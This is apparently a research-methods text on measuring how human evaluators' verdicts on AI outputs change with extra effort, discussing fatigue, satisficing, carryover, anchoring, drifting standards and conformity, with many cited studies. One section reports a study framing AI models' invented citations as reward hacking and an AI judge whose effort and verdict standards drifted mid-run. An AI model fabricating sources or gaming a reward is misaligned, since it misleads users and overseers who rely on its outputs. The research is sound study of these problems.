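*Monotonicity* means that nobody does the opposite of what the assignment encourages. This holds for time if the software ends the judgment after one minute, because people in that group can't take longer. It may fail for a search engine, because people without one can use their phones. Someone might search on her phone when the study offers no search tool, but not bother when it offers a clumsy one. If some people do this, the estimate is no longer the average effect on compliers. Even if nobody does, researchers have to count searches in both groups. If 10% of the control group search anyway, the difference in take-up is 30 points instead of 40, and an assignment effect of 8 points implies a complier effect of about 27 points.

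The cooperation replication shows why take-up in both groups matters. Rand divided the upper end of the overall interval, 1.86 points, by the 34.1% of people who obeyed the time limit, and estimated that the effect on them could be at most 5.45 points. But 7.5% of the delay group also decided in less than ten seconds, so take-up differed by only 26.6 percentage points and the upper limit is about 7 points. Both limits are below the 10.37 points found after exclusions. Neither is secure, because both assume that the time limit affected choices only by making people decide in less than ten seconds, and someone who hurries but still takes twelve seconds has also felt the time pressure.

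Even if all the assumptions hold, the complier effect is an average over only the people whom a change in the instrument can induce to take part (Angrist and Imbens, 1995, *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*). In the example above, the 600 people who ignored the extra time might have reversed more or less often than the others if they had used it. A study could test this by raising take-up, for instance by paying people to write a short summary of what they found. It should then also pay the one-minute group for a summary, so that payment and writing do not differ between the groups.

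### Effort that evaluators choose for themselves

Recording how hard each evaluator worked and comparing verdicts made with more and less effort can mislead, as a study of an AI judge shows. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) studied how often AI models invent citations. An automatic check against databases labeled many citations as fabricated or unverifiable, and an AI judge with web search then examined 31,980 of them. The judge also reported how much effort it had put into checking each one.

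Naboulsi noticed that the judge's behavior changed during the run:

| Citations, in order | Average effort | No effort | "Real" | "Fabricated" | "Unverifiable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 16,500 | 2.03 | 1.6% | 46.4% | 36.9% | 16.7% |
| Next 7,500 | 1.66 | 12.9% | 37.1% | 49.1% | 13.8% |
| Last 7,980 | 2.09 | 1.1% | 43.2% | 49.8% | 7.1% |

The judge's reported effort fell and then recovered, but its share of "fabricated" verdicts rose and stayed high. The mix of citations had hardly changed. Even among citations with some reported effort, that share rose from 37% to 52% between the first two periods, so the increase did not come only from the judge skipping checks and calling the unchecked citations fabricated. Naboulsi could not establish the cause. Normal effort therefore did not guarantee that the judge was applying the same standard as before, and the same could be true of human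 evaluators whose active time looks normal.

Within the first period, the judge at its highest level of effort called 58% of citations fabricated, but when it reported no effort, it called 91% real. As Naboulsi points out, effort depends partly on what the judge is finding, because a citation found on the first lookup never needs a third. These figures therefore don't show that checking a citation makes the judge more likely to reject it. Similarly, human evaluators may spend longest on the answers they find hardest, and those verdicts could reverse most often even if the extra time had no effect.

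After the judge's effort had recovered, Naboulsi also had it re-examine 500 citations, 250 from each of the first two periods, using the same prompts. After weighting, 16.9% of verdicts from the first period and 16.3% from the second changed. The verdicts from the low-effort period were therefore no less repeatable, although a difference of several points could have gone unnoticed in samples this small.

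A count of lookups also does not show what the judge checked. The judge reached a verdict on 48.5% of legal citations after a single lookup and called 90% of those real. Naboulsi suspects that some of these lookups confirmed that a case existed but not that the volume and page number were correct. A person checking a drug dose could similarly find the right leaflet but read the entry for the wrong age group.

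Researchers have to assign extra checking at random to measure its effect. For example, they could have evaluators stop after one lookup on a random half of the items and make at least three on the other half. Some of the required lookups would be careless, so they would still need to inspect the logs and compare the two halves as assigned.

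## Whether verdicts have settled or evaluators have stopped working

Suppose 100 people have each spent an hour checking the medical answer with the misstated dose. In a second hour, only two of them reverse their verdicts, no more than in the same-effort control. There may be nothing left to find that would change anyone's mind, or the evaluators may have stopped looking. Activity logs alone aren't enough to tell which.

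Exhaustion can come about through fatigue, satisficing or disengagement, and each leaves different traces.

*Fatigue* is a reduced capacity to work. A tired evaluator is still trying, but she may read a dosage table twice without noticing that it applies only to adults. She makes more errors, mostly where the work needs concentration, and she may feel less confident because she knows she is tired. How long she takes is hard to predict. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, point out that tired people might spend less time because they gather less information, or more time because each piece takes them longer. A tired evaluator would respond to new evidence if it was short and clear, but could miss it in a long document.

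*Satisficing* means stopping at an answer that seems good enough. Krosnick (1991) applied the idea to survey respondents, who often give an acceptable answer because finding the best one would take more effort. An evaluator who satisfices stops searching once she finds one reputable page that agrees with the medical answer. She feels confident and leaves most of the extra time unused, but another search would have caught her errors. She doesn't look for pages that contradict the answer, though she changes her verdict if someone shows her one.

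*Disengagement* means no longer trying. The evaluator repeats his last verdict just to finish, either within seconds or after leaving the page open. He makes errors even on easy items and ignores new evidence because he doesn't read it. His stated confidence means little, since he may click any number.

The three often occur together, because someone who is tired has more reason to settle for a good-enough answer and eventually to give up.

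High confidence is a poor sign that a verdict has settled. *The illusion of information adequacy* describes an experiment in which some people made a recommendation after getting only half of the available information. Their average confidence was 0.71, compared with 0.65 among people who had all of it. When some of the first group then saw the other half, their confidence fell to 0.67.

### How soon people make up their minds

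*People use less information than they think to make up their minds* (Klein and O'Brien, 2018) compares how much information people expect to use with how much they do use. In the first experiment, 207 online participants could see up to 40 paintings in the same unfamiliar style. Everyone started with a collage of all the paintings and one full-size example. Half then looked at the paintings one at a time and said when they had decided whether they liked the style. The others predicted how many paintings they would need to see to decide. On average, they predicted 16.3, but the participants who looked at the paintings needed only 3.5.

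Impatience to finish is an unlikely explanation, because participants knew they would have to view all 40 paintings whatever they said. The same pattern appeared with other materials:

| Judgment | Predicted or supplied | Used |
|---|---|---|
| Whether they liked a style of painting | 16.3 paintings | 3.5 |
| Whether they liked a vegetable juice | 3.6 small cups | 1.5 |
| Whether someone was, for example, a bad student or neighbor | 5.3 bad outcomes in a row | 3.5 |
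| Whether someone was, for example, a good student or neighbor | 5.5 good outcomes in a row | 3.4 |
| Whether they liked a daily email service | 3.4 days | 3.0 |
| What a job applicant was like as a manager | 3.8 essays | 2.1 |

In the last experiment, 124 business students wrote as many essays as they thought a hiring manager would need to form an impression of them. Real hiring managers then read the essays one by one and stopped when they had seen enough.

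Like the participants in Klein and O'Brien's experiments, evaluators in an effort schedule may form their verdicts at an early level and give later material little weight, even if they expected to consider all of it. Researchers therefore can't rely on evaluators' predictions of how much evidence they will use. But the experiments recorded when people first made up their minds, not whether the remaining paintings would have changed their minds. Most of the judgments were also matters of taste or first impressions, and Klein and O'Brien expect people to gather more information when the stakes are very high, as in sentencing a criminal.

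### The dispute over decision fatigue

*Decision fatigue* is the idea that making many decisions in a row makes later ones worse, or at least more likely to follow an easy default. In an effort schedule, the easy default is to repeat the previous verdict, so decision fatigue could flatten a reversal curve.

The best-known evidence comes from Israeli parole hearings. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, analyzed 1,112 rulings that eight judges made over 50 days. Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favor fell from about 65% to nearly zero within each session, and returned to about 65% after a break. Danziger and colleagues suggested that judges became mentally depleted and fell back on the status quo, which was to refuse. Refusals did seem to take less work, since they took 5.2 minutes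 on average, compared with 7.4 for favorable rulings, and the written decisions were about half as long.

Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, objected that the order of cases was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer usually went last in a session and were less likely to succeed. The boards also tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they accounted for whether prisoners had a lawyer.

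A subtler objection is that the judges may have been managing their time. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, simulated a judge who never tires and makes no errors, but avoids starting a case that would run past the end of the session. Favorable rulings take longer, so with five minutes left this judge could finish only 12% of the cases that would end favorably, compared with 46% of the others. The cases decided late in a session are therefore mostly refusals, and the share of favorable rulings fell about as steeply in the simulation as in the real data. Danziger and colleagues had also left out the last 5% of cases in each session, which exaggerates the decline. Glöckner also thought the original effect, a difference of 1.96 standard deviations, was implausibly large. By comparison, 23 laboratories that repeated an experiment on mental depletion found an average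 effect of 0.04.

Two members of the original team have since studied new data from the same setting. In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) analyzed 804 rulings and found that the chance of parole fell from about 60% to around 30% as judges got further from their last break. Prisoners who appeared later were again less likely to have a lawyer, but adjusting for this did not remove the decline. Meier and colleagues also tested several of Glöckner's predictions and found little sign that the decline was mainly caused by how judges planned session lengths. The effect appears real in these courts, though much smaller than the 2011 figures suggested. Its cause could still be hunger or mood rather than the number of decisions.

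Studies of other courts found modest or different effects. *Pretrial release judgments and decision fatigue* (Shroff and Vamvourellis, 2022) reports that pretrial release rates in a large American city declined slightly in the hours before lunch and dinner. *The Effects of Decision Fatigue on Judicial Behavior* (2024) reports that judges in an Arkansas county were less likely to dismiss traffic charges at the end of a session of initial hearings than at the start. Meier and colleagues cite a study of asylum judges that found the opposite, with earlier applicants less likely to succeed.

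These studies show that verdicts shift with the order of cases, but they don't show whether the later verdicts are wrong. Forecasts can be checked for accuracy. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles, including an analysis of 605,835 earnings forecasts by financial analysts. The analysts were less accurate when they issued many forecasts in one day, although a busy day also leaves less time for each forecast.

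Andersson and colleagues ran a stricter test of decision fatigue at a Swedish telephone service where nurses decide how urgently callers need care. They fixed their analysis before they had access to the data on 174 nurses. In the early afternoon, nurses who had worked for an average of 6.5 hours took calls from the same queue as nurses who had worked for 0.6 hours. If decision fatigue mattered, the nurses near the end of their shift should have chosen their usual rating for each type of complaint more often, and should have rated cases as more urgent out of caution. Neither difference was clear. The odds of choosing the usual rating were 7% higher (95% interval from 6% lower to 20% higher), and urgency was 0.05 standard deviations higher (interval from −0.002 to 0.102). A second comparison, between calls just before and just after a break, found slight differences in the opposite direction.

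Andersson and colleagues calculated that their data were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted effect. This overstates the evidence for no effect, because the ratio depends on how large an effect they considered possible in advance, and they allowed for very large ones. The ratio of 22 comes from the urgency ratings in the afternoon comparison. If they had assumed effects of around 0.2 standard deviations, the size they wanted to be able to detect, it would have been close to one. The interval is a better guide, and it includes a small effect but excludes one of 0.2.

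Different people call in the evening than in the morning, partly because local clinics have closed. An analysis of the same calls that ignored this would have seemed to confirm decision fatigue, because nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of callers at around eight in the morning and 19.3% at around six in the evening.

A few hours of demanding work therefore don't reliably make people fall back on defaults. This is somewhat reassuring for a schedule that lasts an afternoon, but the nurses had a new case every few minutes, and someone who rereads the same answer for two hours may get bored in a way the nurses did not. Andersson and colleagues also inferred fatigue from hours worked rather than asking the nurses how tired they were. Researchers who want to rule out exhaustion should test for it in their own study.

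### Tests that separate the causes

The *late-evidence test* introduces decisive new evidence at the last effort level. Suppose 100 evaluators still call the medical answer correct after an hour. Then 50 of them, chosen at random, get the manufacturer's leaflet, which gives a lower maximum dose, and the other 50 get an irrelevant leaflet of the same length. If 45 verdicts reverse in the first group and one in the second, the evaluators were still open to evidence. If only 15 reverse in the first group, most of that group had probably stopped reading.

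To interpret these numbers, researchers need to know how persuasive the leaflet is, which they can measure by showing it to people who have not worked on the item before. If 90% of these people call the answer incorrect, 45 out of 50 is the most researchers could expect. With 50 people in each group, a study would have a better than 90% chance of detecting a drop from 90% to 60%.

How the evidence appears also affects who notices it. Almost anyone who is still reading, even a tired evaluator, will notice a one-sentence summary at the top of the page, but only someone with the energy and the will to keep reading will find the same fact on the sixth page of a document. Showing each version to a random half of the evaluators helps to distinguish fatigue from disengagement, since a disengaged evaluator is likely to miss the fact in either version.

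The evidence must be genuine, so researchers have to hold some back from the earlier effort levels. For advice about a family dispute, this could be one relative's account of what happened. Evidence that supports an evaluator's current verdict can't reverse it, so researchers should record evaluators' probabilities as well as their verdicts. Some people who ignore strong evidence may be defending an earlier answer, which is a separate problem from exhaustion.

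The late-evidence test can't distinguish an evaluator who satisfices from one who has searched thoroughly, because both will change their verdicts when researchers hand them the leaflet. Researchers can use the *fresh-evaluator test* to tell them apart. They randomly hold back some people from the original pool and later give them the item with the sources and notes the original evaluators collected, but not the verdicts. These fresh evaluators read the file, record a verdict, and then work for another hour.

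Suppose 14 of 100 fresh evaluators reverse their verdicts during the extra hour, compared with 5 of 100 who read the same file and simply judge again. Suppose also that the original evaluators reverse no more often after the extra hour than when they simply judge again. There was apparently still something to find that the original evaluators were no longer finding. They may instead have already considered and rejected the same point without writing it down. Researchers can check by showing them what the fresh evaluators found. If the original evaluators then reverse, they had stopped too soon.

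Raising pay at the last level can show whether evaluators could have done more. Researchers should wait until that level to tell a random half of the evaluators about a substantial bonus, because people who know about it in advance may save their effort for the end. The bonus should reward relevant evidence that is new to the file, whichever side it supports, since a bonus for changing the verdict would itself cause reversals. If the bonus leads to many more reversals, the evaluators had been satisficing or had disengaged. A small response suggests fatigue or stabilization, but not decisively, because strong motivation can help people overcome tiredness.

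If evaluators judge several items in one sitting, researchers should randomize the order. Tired or disengaged evaluators will probably reverse fewer verdicts on items near the end and make more errors on easy known-answer items placed there. The parole dispute shows why the order should be random and why every session should contain a fixed number of items. If a session ends when time runs out, long and difficult items will be missing from the later positions, even if the order was random.

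Researchers can also randomly assign some evaluators to work for two hours at a stretch and others to work for half an hour on each of four days. If the second group reverses its verdicts more often, fatigue may have kept the first group from doing so. However, people who have days between sessions can also forget what they read, discuss the item with friends or think of something new. A control group that judges again on the same four days without extra effort would account for some of these effects, but not for new ideas that build on the added research.

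The table lists the results to expect from each cause acting alone. These predictions follow from the definitions of the causes, not from experiments.

| Test | Stabilization | Fatigue | Satisficing | Disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive evidence in one clear sentence | Most reverse | Most reverse | Most reverse | Few reverse |
| Decisive evidence deep in a long document | Most reverse | Many miss it | Many stop before reaching it | Few reverse |
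| Fresh evaluators continue from the file | No excess reversal | Excess reversal | Excess reversal | Excess reversal |
| Higher pay at the last level | Little change | Small increase in reversals | Large increase | Large increase |
| Item comes late in a random order | Little change | Fewer reversals, more errors | Little change | Fewer reversals, errors even on easy items |
| Work spread over several days | Little change | More reversals | Little change | Some increase if interest returns |

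If a study can run only one of these tests, it should probably run the fresh-evaluator test, which checks most directly whether more work on the item would still change verdicts. The test works only if the fresh evaluators are willing and able to do that work. If they also stop early, an unfinished investigation will look complete. Giving them the late-evidence test as well would show whether they were paying attention.

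### When stopping early is reasonable

An evaluator who stops before her time runs out may have good reason to. If she has found the official leaflet and it plainly contradicts the answer, another hour of searching is unlikely to change her verdict. Economists who study *rational inattention* assume that people weigh mental effort against the expected benefit of a better decision. By this reasoning, unused time is a sign that the evaluator has finished, and researchers who count it as a failure are measuring diligence whether or not it improves the verdict.

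Studies have found that extra effort can fail to improve accuracy or even reduce it. In another of Klein and O'Brien's experiments, people looked at photographs of the two candidates in each of 20 American Senate elections and guessed who had won. Those who saw each pair for five seconds did no better than those who saw it for one second, with about 15 correct guesses in every group. When other participants could give up part of their winnings for a longer look, 60% did, but it did not make them more accurate. *Not Too Much and Not Too Little* cites several studies in which accuracy rose with the amount of information and time people used, then fell beyond some point.

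Such results show only that some tasks need little effort. Klein and O'Brien deliberately chose elections in which looking competent was the best predictor of winning, and detecting a misstated dose takes longer than one second. People also seem to be poor judges of when more information will help. Most people who could buy more time to look at the candidates bought time they didn't need, and people who tried the email service overestimated how much each later day would add to their opinion. An evaluator's belief that she has done enough is therefore weak evidence that she has.

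An evaluator may also stop at a point that is reasonable for her but too early for the people who rely on her verdict. Suppose she earns $10 for a correct verdict, and another hour of work would raise her chance of being correct by 2 percentage points. That hour would earn her only 20 cents on average, so she stops. If a developer uses a million such verdicts to train an AI system, about 20,000 of them will be errors that another hour on each verdict would have prevented.

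Researchers can test whether evaluators were justified in stopping early by paying a random sample of them, perhaps a tenth, to do another hour of specified work, such as checking three more sources and summarizing each. If these evaluators reverse their verdicts no more often than a control group that judges again without the extra work, the others would have gained little from doing that kind of work, though other kinds might still have changed their verdicts.

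## What changes when the same person judges the item again

An evaluator can use all her time, stay alert and still keep a verdict only because she gave it earlier. To count reversals, researchers must ask the same person twice, so they always risk this carryover. They could avoid it by using different people at each effort level, but those people would also differ in expertise, strictness and taste.

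Asking the same people twice also requires far fewer people than asking two separate groups. Suppose 200 people judge an AI-written answer after one minute and again after twenty. Thirty switch from approving to not approving and ten switch the other way, so approval falls from 70% to 60%. The 95% interval for this drop is 4 to 16 percentage points. With separate groups of 200, the interval would be about 1 to 19 points. Matching the precision of the repeated design would take about 470 people in each group, or 940 in total instead of 200.

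When an evaluator judges an item again, she may remember her first verdict or defend it. She may also have become better at the task or changed her standards, and either of these changes can produce reversals that the extra effort did not cause.

### A group that judges only at high effort

The basic remedy is to add a *high-effort-only group*, whose members first see the item at the higher effort level. Suppose researchers randomly divide 400 people into two groups. In the first, 70% approve of the answer after one minute, and 64% approve when they judge it again with twenty minutes. The second group has twenty minutes from the start, and 52% approve. Having judged the answer before raised approval at twenty minutes by an estimated 12 points (95% interval about 2 to 22). The extra time lowered approval by 18 points when the two groups' first verdicts are compared, but by only 6 points when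 the first group judged the answer again.

Bago and colleagues included such a group, whose participants gave a single, unhurried answer. Both groups should judge during the same period. If the lower effort level is long, they should also have the same total time, because otherwise the repeat group will have done more work.

A comparison of approval rates can badly understate carryover, because people defend verdicts on both sides. Suppose a first verdict makes people k points more likely to give the same verdict later than they would otherwise have been. If a share f approve at first, carryover raises later approval among them and lowers it among everyone else, so the overall change is

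fk − (1 − f)k = k(2f − 1).

In the example, f is 0.7 and the change is 12 points, so k is 30. Carryover would then have prevented reversals in 30% of all verdicts, although the approval rates differ by only 12 points. If first verdicts split evenly, the approval rates would not differ, however large k was. Researchers should therefore test for carryover on items where most people give the same first verdict.

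### How much people remember

*The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment* points out that recalling the earlier rating is a bigger problem than recognizing the item, since people like to be consistent and may repeat a rating they remember.

Schwarz, Revilla and Weber (2020), in *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions*, asked 115 current and former students in Barcelona how easy they found it to deal with important problems in their lives, on a scale from 0 to 10. About 20 minutes and 127 questions later, they asked the students whether they remembered their answer, then asked them to repeat it or make their best guess. Overall, 60% gave the same number.

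Some of these students would have matched their earlier answer anyway, by chance or because their opinion had not changed. Schwarz and her coauthors therefore used a method from a 1990 study by Van Meurs and Saris, which compares people who say they remember their answer with people who say they don't. The table gives the percentage in each group who matched their earlier answer exactly:

| Time between answers | Everyone | Said they remembered | Said they did not | Difference |
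|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 minutes | 57 to 72 | 70 | 36 | 34 |
| 20 minutes | 60 | 66 | 49 | 17 |
| 4 months | 29 | 34 | 27 | 7 |

The first row comes from Van Meurs and Saris, who asked members of a Dutch panel six questions. The last row comes from *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys* (Rettig and Struminskaya, 2023), which tested 3,809 members of a German panel on questions about the environment.

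The differences are rough estimates of the effect of memory. People who say they remember an answer may also hold firmer opinions, which would lead them to repeat it anyway. The estimates also apply only to people who said they remembered. After four months that was 31% of cases, so memory would explain about 2% of all answers, compared with about 11% after twenty minutes. The researchers also measured how many people could repeat their old answer from memory when asked to, which may differ from how many would do so when asked for a new judgment.

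Evaluators in an effort schedule probably remember more than these survey respondents did. A verdict of "incorrect" is easier to remember than a 7 on an 11-point scale, and an hour of research is more memorable than one survey question among many. Evaluators may remember firm verdicts best, since Rettig and Struminskaya found that people were 16 percentage points more likely to say they remembered an answer if it was at either end of the scale, and about 5 points more likely to reproduce it correctly.

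The effects of practice can also last for months. Schwarz and colleagues cite research in which practice still affected people's scores on neuropsychological tests after 12 to 16 weeks. An evaluator who has already checked one drug dose knows where to find the leaflet the next time. The same-effort control partly deals with this because its members have had the same practice.

### Commitment to a first verdict

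Making a choice can change how people weigh the evidence that follows, even when it follows within seconds. In *Choices change the temporal weighting of decision evidence*, Talluri, Urai and colleagues (2021) reanalyzed two experiments first reported by Bronfman and colleagues (2015) and Talluri and colleagues (2018). In one, 20 participants saw eight numbers, then eight more, and estimated the average of all sixteen. After the first eight, they either judged whether those numbers averaged more or less than 50 or just pressed the space bar. The other experiment had the same structure, but participants estimated the average direction of moving dots.

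Talluri and colleagues modeled each estimate as

estimate = w₁ × early evidence + w₂ × late evidence + noise.

An accurate participant would give both halves equal weight. Participants gave the second half less weight (w₂) after making a choice than after only pressing a key, and the difference was enough to reverse which half had more influence. After a choice, they also gave more weight to late evidence that supported it than to late evidence that contradicted it. If evaluators of AI outputs behave the same way, someone who has recorded "correct" will give too little weight to a leaflet that shows the answer is wrong.

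These were quick judgments of numbers and dots, which people have little reason to defend. The design may also have contributed to the result. Among trials with a choice, half of the dot trials and two-thirds of the number trials ended right after it, so participants may have been less prepared for further evidence. That could explain why they paid less attention to late evidence in general, but not why they discounted contradictory evidence in particular.

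A randomized trial with a more realistic task found no clear sign of commitment. In *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) had 108 computer scientists, mostly PhD students, review a made-up paper. They were testing for *anchoring*, in which people start from an initial value and adjust it too little. Half of the reviewers first saw a figure in which the paper's method raised a score from 2.21 to 2.23 on a five-point scale. After they submitted their reviews, the experimenter pretended that an animation had failed to load and asked them to refresh the page. The working animation showed a rise to 2.63, and the reviewers could then revise their review scores. The other half saw the working animation from the start, so they were in effect a high-effort-only group.

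| Average score | First review, weak result | Revised review, strong result | Strong result from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1 to 10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Support for conclusions (1 to 4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

The design pushes first verdicts in one direction, so carryover from verdicts that start too high can't cancel out carryover from verdicts that start too low. If reviewers had anchored on their first scores, their revised scores would have stayed below those of the group that saw the strong result from the start. Their revised overall scores were only 0.13 points lower, and their revised scores for the paper's evidence were slightly higher.

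The trial was too small to rule out anchoring. Liu and colleagues designed it to detect a difference of 0.25 points in the overall score, but scores varied more than they expected. The 95% interval for the 0.13-point gap runs from about −0.4 to 0.7, and the weak result had lowered first scores by only about 0.5, so the overall scores are compatible with both no anchoring and very strong anchoring. The scores for the paper's evidence, which the weak result had affected more, count more clearly against strong anchoring.

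Unsure reviewers may also anchor more. Among reviewers who reported low confidence (13 in each group), revised overall scores averaged 5.62, while scores from those who saw the strong result from the start averaged 6.15. Among confident reviewers, both averages were 6.00. With so few unsure reviewers, the difference could easily be due to chance. If the effect is real, it would matter for effort schedules, because many of their first verdicts are guesses.

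Reviewers in the trial could change their scores without embarrassment, because a web page had apparently failed and they had made no mistake. They also worked alone, so they had no need to look consistent in front of colleagues. An evaluator who missed a misstated dose may be more reluctant to change her verdict, because she would have to admit an oversight.

The trial also shows why a low reversal rate is not evidence of commitment to the earlier score. At the 2016 NeurIPS machine learning conference, reviewers changed their scores in fewer than 10% of reviews after the authors replied, which could reflect stubbornness or weak replies. In the trial, 39 of 54 reviewers left their overall score unchanged even though the paper's main result had become much stronger. Yet the scores of the 54 as a group ended close to those of the group that had given no earlier scores.

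### When the extra help is an AI tool

Researchers who offer evaluators an AI tool as a form of extra effort have to decide when to show them its output. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared two procedures with 19 veterinary radiologists, who each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven radiologists saw the AI tool's conclusions from the start. The other eight recorded their own diagnoses first and could revise them after seeing the tool's conclusions.

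Those eight radiologists changed only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses. The changes equaled about 5% of the cases in which they had disagreed with the tool, which is a fairer measure because most findings were absent and uncontroversial. When the tool flagged a finding, their final diagnoses included it 65% of the time, compared with 71% among radiologists who saw the flags from the start.

The eight may have been biased toward their own diagnoses, or the eleven may have relied too much on the tool. The tool was more accurate overall than the radiologists in either group, which suggests that more of them should have changed their minds. But on findings that experts seldom dispute, those who saw the tool's conclusions from the start were right less often when the tool was wrong (62% versus 66%) and slightly more often when it was right (96% versus 94%). These differences are uncertain because they are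 small and the study had only 19 radiologists.

When the higher effort level includes advice, members of the high-effort-only group may anchor on the advice if they see it at once. Their verdicts will then differ from the repeat group's even if nobody in the repeat group defends a first verdict. Researchers can avoid this by having both groups first study the item without advice, but asking only the repeat group to record a verdict before the advice appears.

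### Standards that shift between verdicts

People can also judge the same thing differently because they have come to expect more. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors write a prompt, read answers from two anonymous AI models, and vote for either answer, a tie, or both being bad. The analysis covers about 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions did not change.

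For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. A changing mix of voters could cause this, so Chen and colleagues also followed individual voters. When the same voter judged the same pair more than a month apart, the increase was 2.30 points a month (95% interval about 1.0 to 3.6). If memory and commitment had kept voters' verdicts consistent, this increase should have been smaller than the overall one, but there is no sign that it was.

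The models stayed the same, but each vote concerned a new prompt and new answers, so the voters were not judging a fixed item, which an effort schedule requires. Controlling for the prompts' language, subject and difficulty barely changed the result, though the data did not include the text itself. The data also counted each network address as one voter, although several people might share an address.

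Voters may have raised the standard an answer had to meet, or they may have read more closely and noticed more flaws. The difference matters for a study of effort, because closer reading is extra effort, while a higher standard changes the question voters are answering. The votes don't show which happened. Chen and colleagues suggest using answers with known flaws to test whether voters had become better at finding them.

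Verdicts about which answer was better changed much less over time. In 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points, but among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend. Researchers can therefore make verdicts more comparable over time by asking which answer is better, but they then don't learn whether either answer is good enough.

Using different people doesn't solve the problem if they judge later. Voters who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote, by 1.25 points for each month of later arrival. A high-effort-only group that started four months after the repeat group's first round might therefore be harsher for reasons unrelated to effort or carryover. Both this group and the same-effort control should judge at the same time as the repeat group's second round.

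Researchers can also include reference items that evaluators judge with the same effort in every round, and subtract any change in those verdicts from the change on the other items. Chen and colleagues tested a version of this on 18 models. The share of "both are bad" votes on pairs that included a given model rose by an average of 1.40 points a month. After they subtracted the monthly changes on pairs without that model, the average rise was 0.19 points. Reference items work only if standards shift by about the same amount for every item, as they mostly did here.

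### Delays, disguises, withheld answers and probabilities

The simplest way to weaken memory is to wait. Two weeks is probably too short, since about 40% of respondents in Van Meurs and Saris's study still repeated their answers exactly. After four months, little of the agreement seems to come from memory. But if standards shifted as fast as they did among repeat voters on Chatbot Arena, the share of "both are bad" verdicts would rise by about 9 percentage points over those four months. Some evaluators will drop out, and those who return will have forgotten much of what they found, so they will spend part of the added time redoing their research.

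Researchers can instead disguise the repeat by placing it among other items, as Ulery and colleagues did with the fingerprint examiners. This works less well when people can recognize the material. In *Mapping between EQ‐5D‐3L and EQ‐5D‐5L*, 863 people received two versions of the same short health questionnaire. According to the interviewers, 23% of those under 35 noticed the repetition, compared with about half of those aged 60 or over. An evaluator who has spent twenty minutes on an answer will be more likely to recognize it, and rewording it would change the item. Filler items also take time. If each takes twenty minutes, hiding one repeat among nine others adds three hours per evaluator.

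A distracting task takes little time but may not make evaluators forget their first answers. Schwarz and colleagues had about half of their students spend a minute judging the grammar of sentences containing parts of the original question and its possible answers. These students were no worse at reproducing their answers (63% succeeded, compared with 58% of the others), and more of them said they remembered their answers. A cover story can hide a study's purpose even when evaluators can tell that they are judging the same item again. Liu and colleagues told reviewers that the study was about animated figures, and none of them guessed that it was about revising reviews. Researchers who deceive evaluators have to explain the deception afterward, which makes it difficult to use the same people again.

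*Withheld first answers* target commitment more directly. Evaluators see the item at the lower effort level but do not record a verdict, like the participants who only pressed a key in the experiments with numbers and dots. Suppose researchers add such a group to the earlier example, and 55% of its members approve after twenty minutes:

| First minute | Approve after twenty minutes |
|---|---|
| Read the answer and recorded a verdict | 64% |
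| Read the answer, recorded nothing | 55% |
| Did not see the answer | 52% |

Recording a verdict would then account for 9 of the 12 points, and the earlier reading for the other 3. Researchers can't count reversals among people who gave no first verdict, and some of those people will have silently made up their minds. The extra group also has to be large, because a 90% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two groups takes about 2,100 people in each.

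Asking for a probability at first might weaken commitment while still recording a first verdict. Someone who has recorded 60% can later say 45% without flatly contradicting herself, and she is less likely to remember the exact figure than a plain "correct". This is still a guess, because Talluri and colleagues only compared choosing between two options with making no choice. To test it, researchers could randomly ask for either a category or a probability at the lower effort level, then ask everyone for a category at the higher one. However, probabilities near 50% may produce spurious reversals.

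Researchers can't observe how much delays and disguises reduce carryover. If they can afford only one precaution, they should choose the high-effort-only group, because it lets them estimate how far the first verdict moved the later ones.

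## Whether evaluators converge on reasons or on each other

Suppose nine people judge the medical answer with the misstated dose. After twenty minutes alone, six call it correct and three call it incorrect. They then read one another's verdicts and comments and judge again, and all nine call it correct. The three may have changed their verdicts because an argument convinced them, or only because they saw that most people disagreed with them.

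Psychologists distinguish two ways in which people sway each other's judgments. Under *informational influence*, people treat what others think as evidence about the item. Under *normative influence*, they go along because disagreeing is uncomfortable or against their interests. Asch's conformity experiments tested whether a participant would repeat an obviously wrong answer given by others in the group, who were secretly working for the experimenter. *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) names these experiments as one inspiration for its method.

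Both kinds of influence narrow disagreement because they can pull a minority toward the majority. Delphi panels are anonymous so that nobody loses face by dissenting or changing their mind, but Bolger and Wright (2011) reviewed the psychological research in *Improving the Delphi process* and concluded that panelists still feel both kinds of pressure. For example, a panelist's confidence may signal status rather than knowledge. Consensus can also make the outcome less accurate when a minority is right.

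Following a majority can be sensible. Suppose evaluators are right 60% of the time, independently of each other, and the two possible verdicts are equally likely to be correct at the start. Each evaluator's verdict shifts the odds in its favor by a factor of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If four others disagree with an evaluator and two agree, the net count is one against her, including her own verdict, so she should think it 60% likely that she is wrong. If twelve disagree and six agree, the net count is five, the odds that she is wrong are 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, and the probability is 88%. But if the twelve all relied on the same website, their verdicts are little more evidence than one of them would be.

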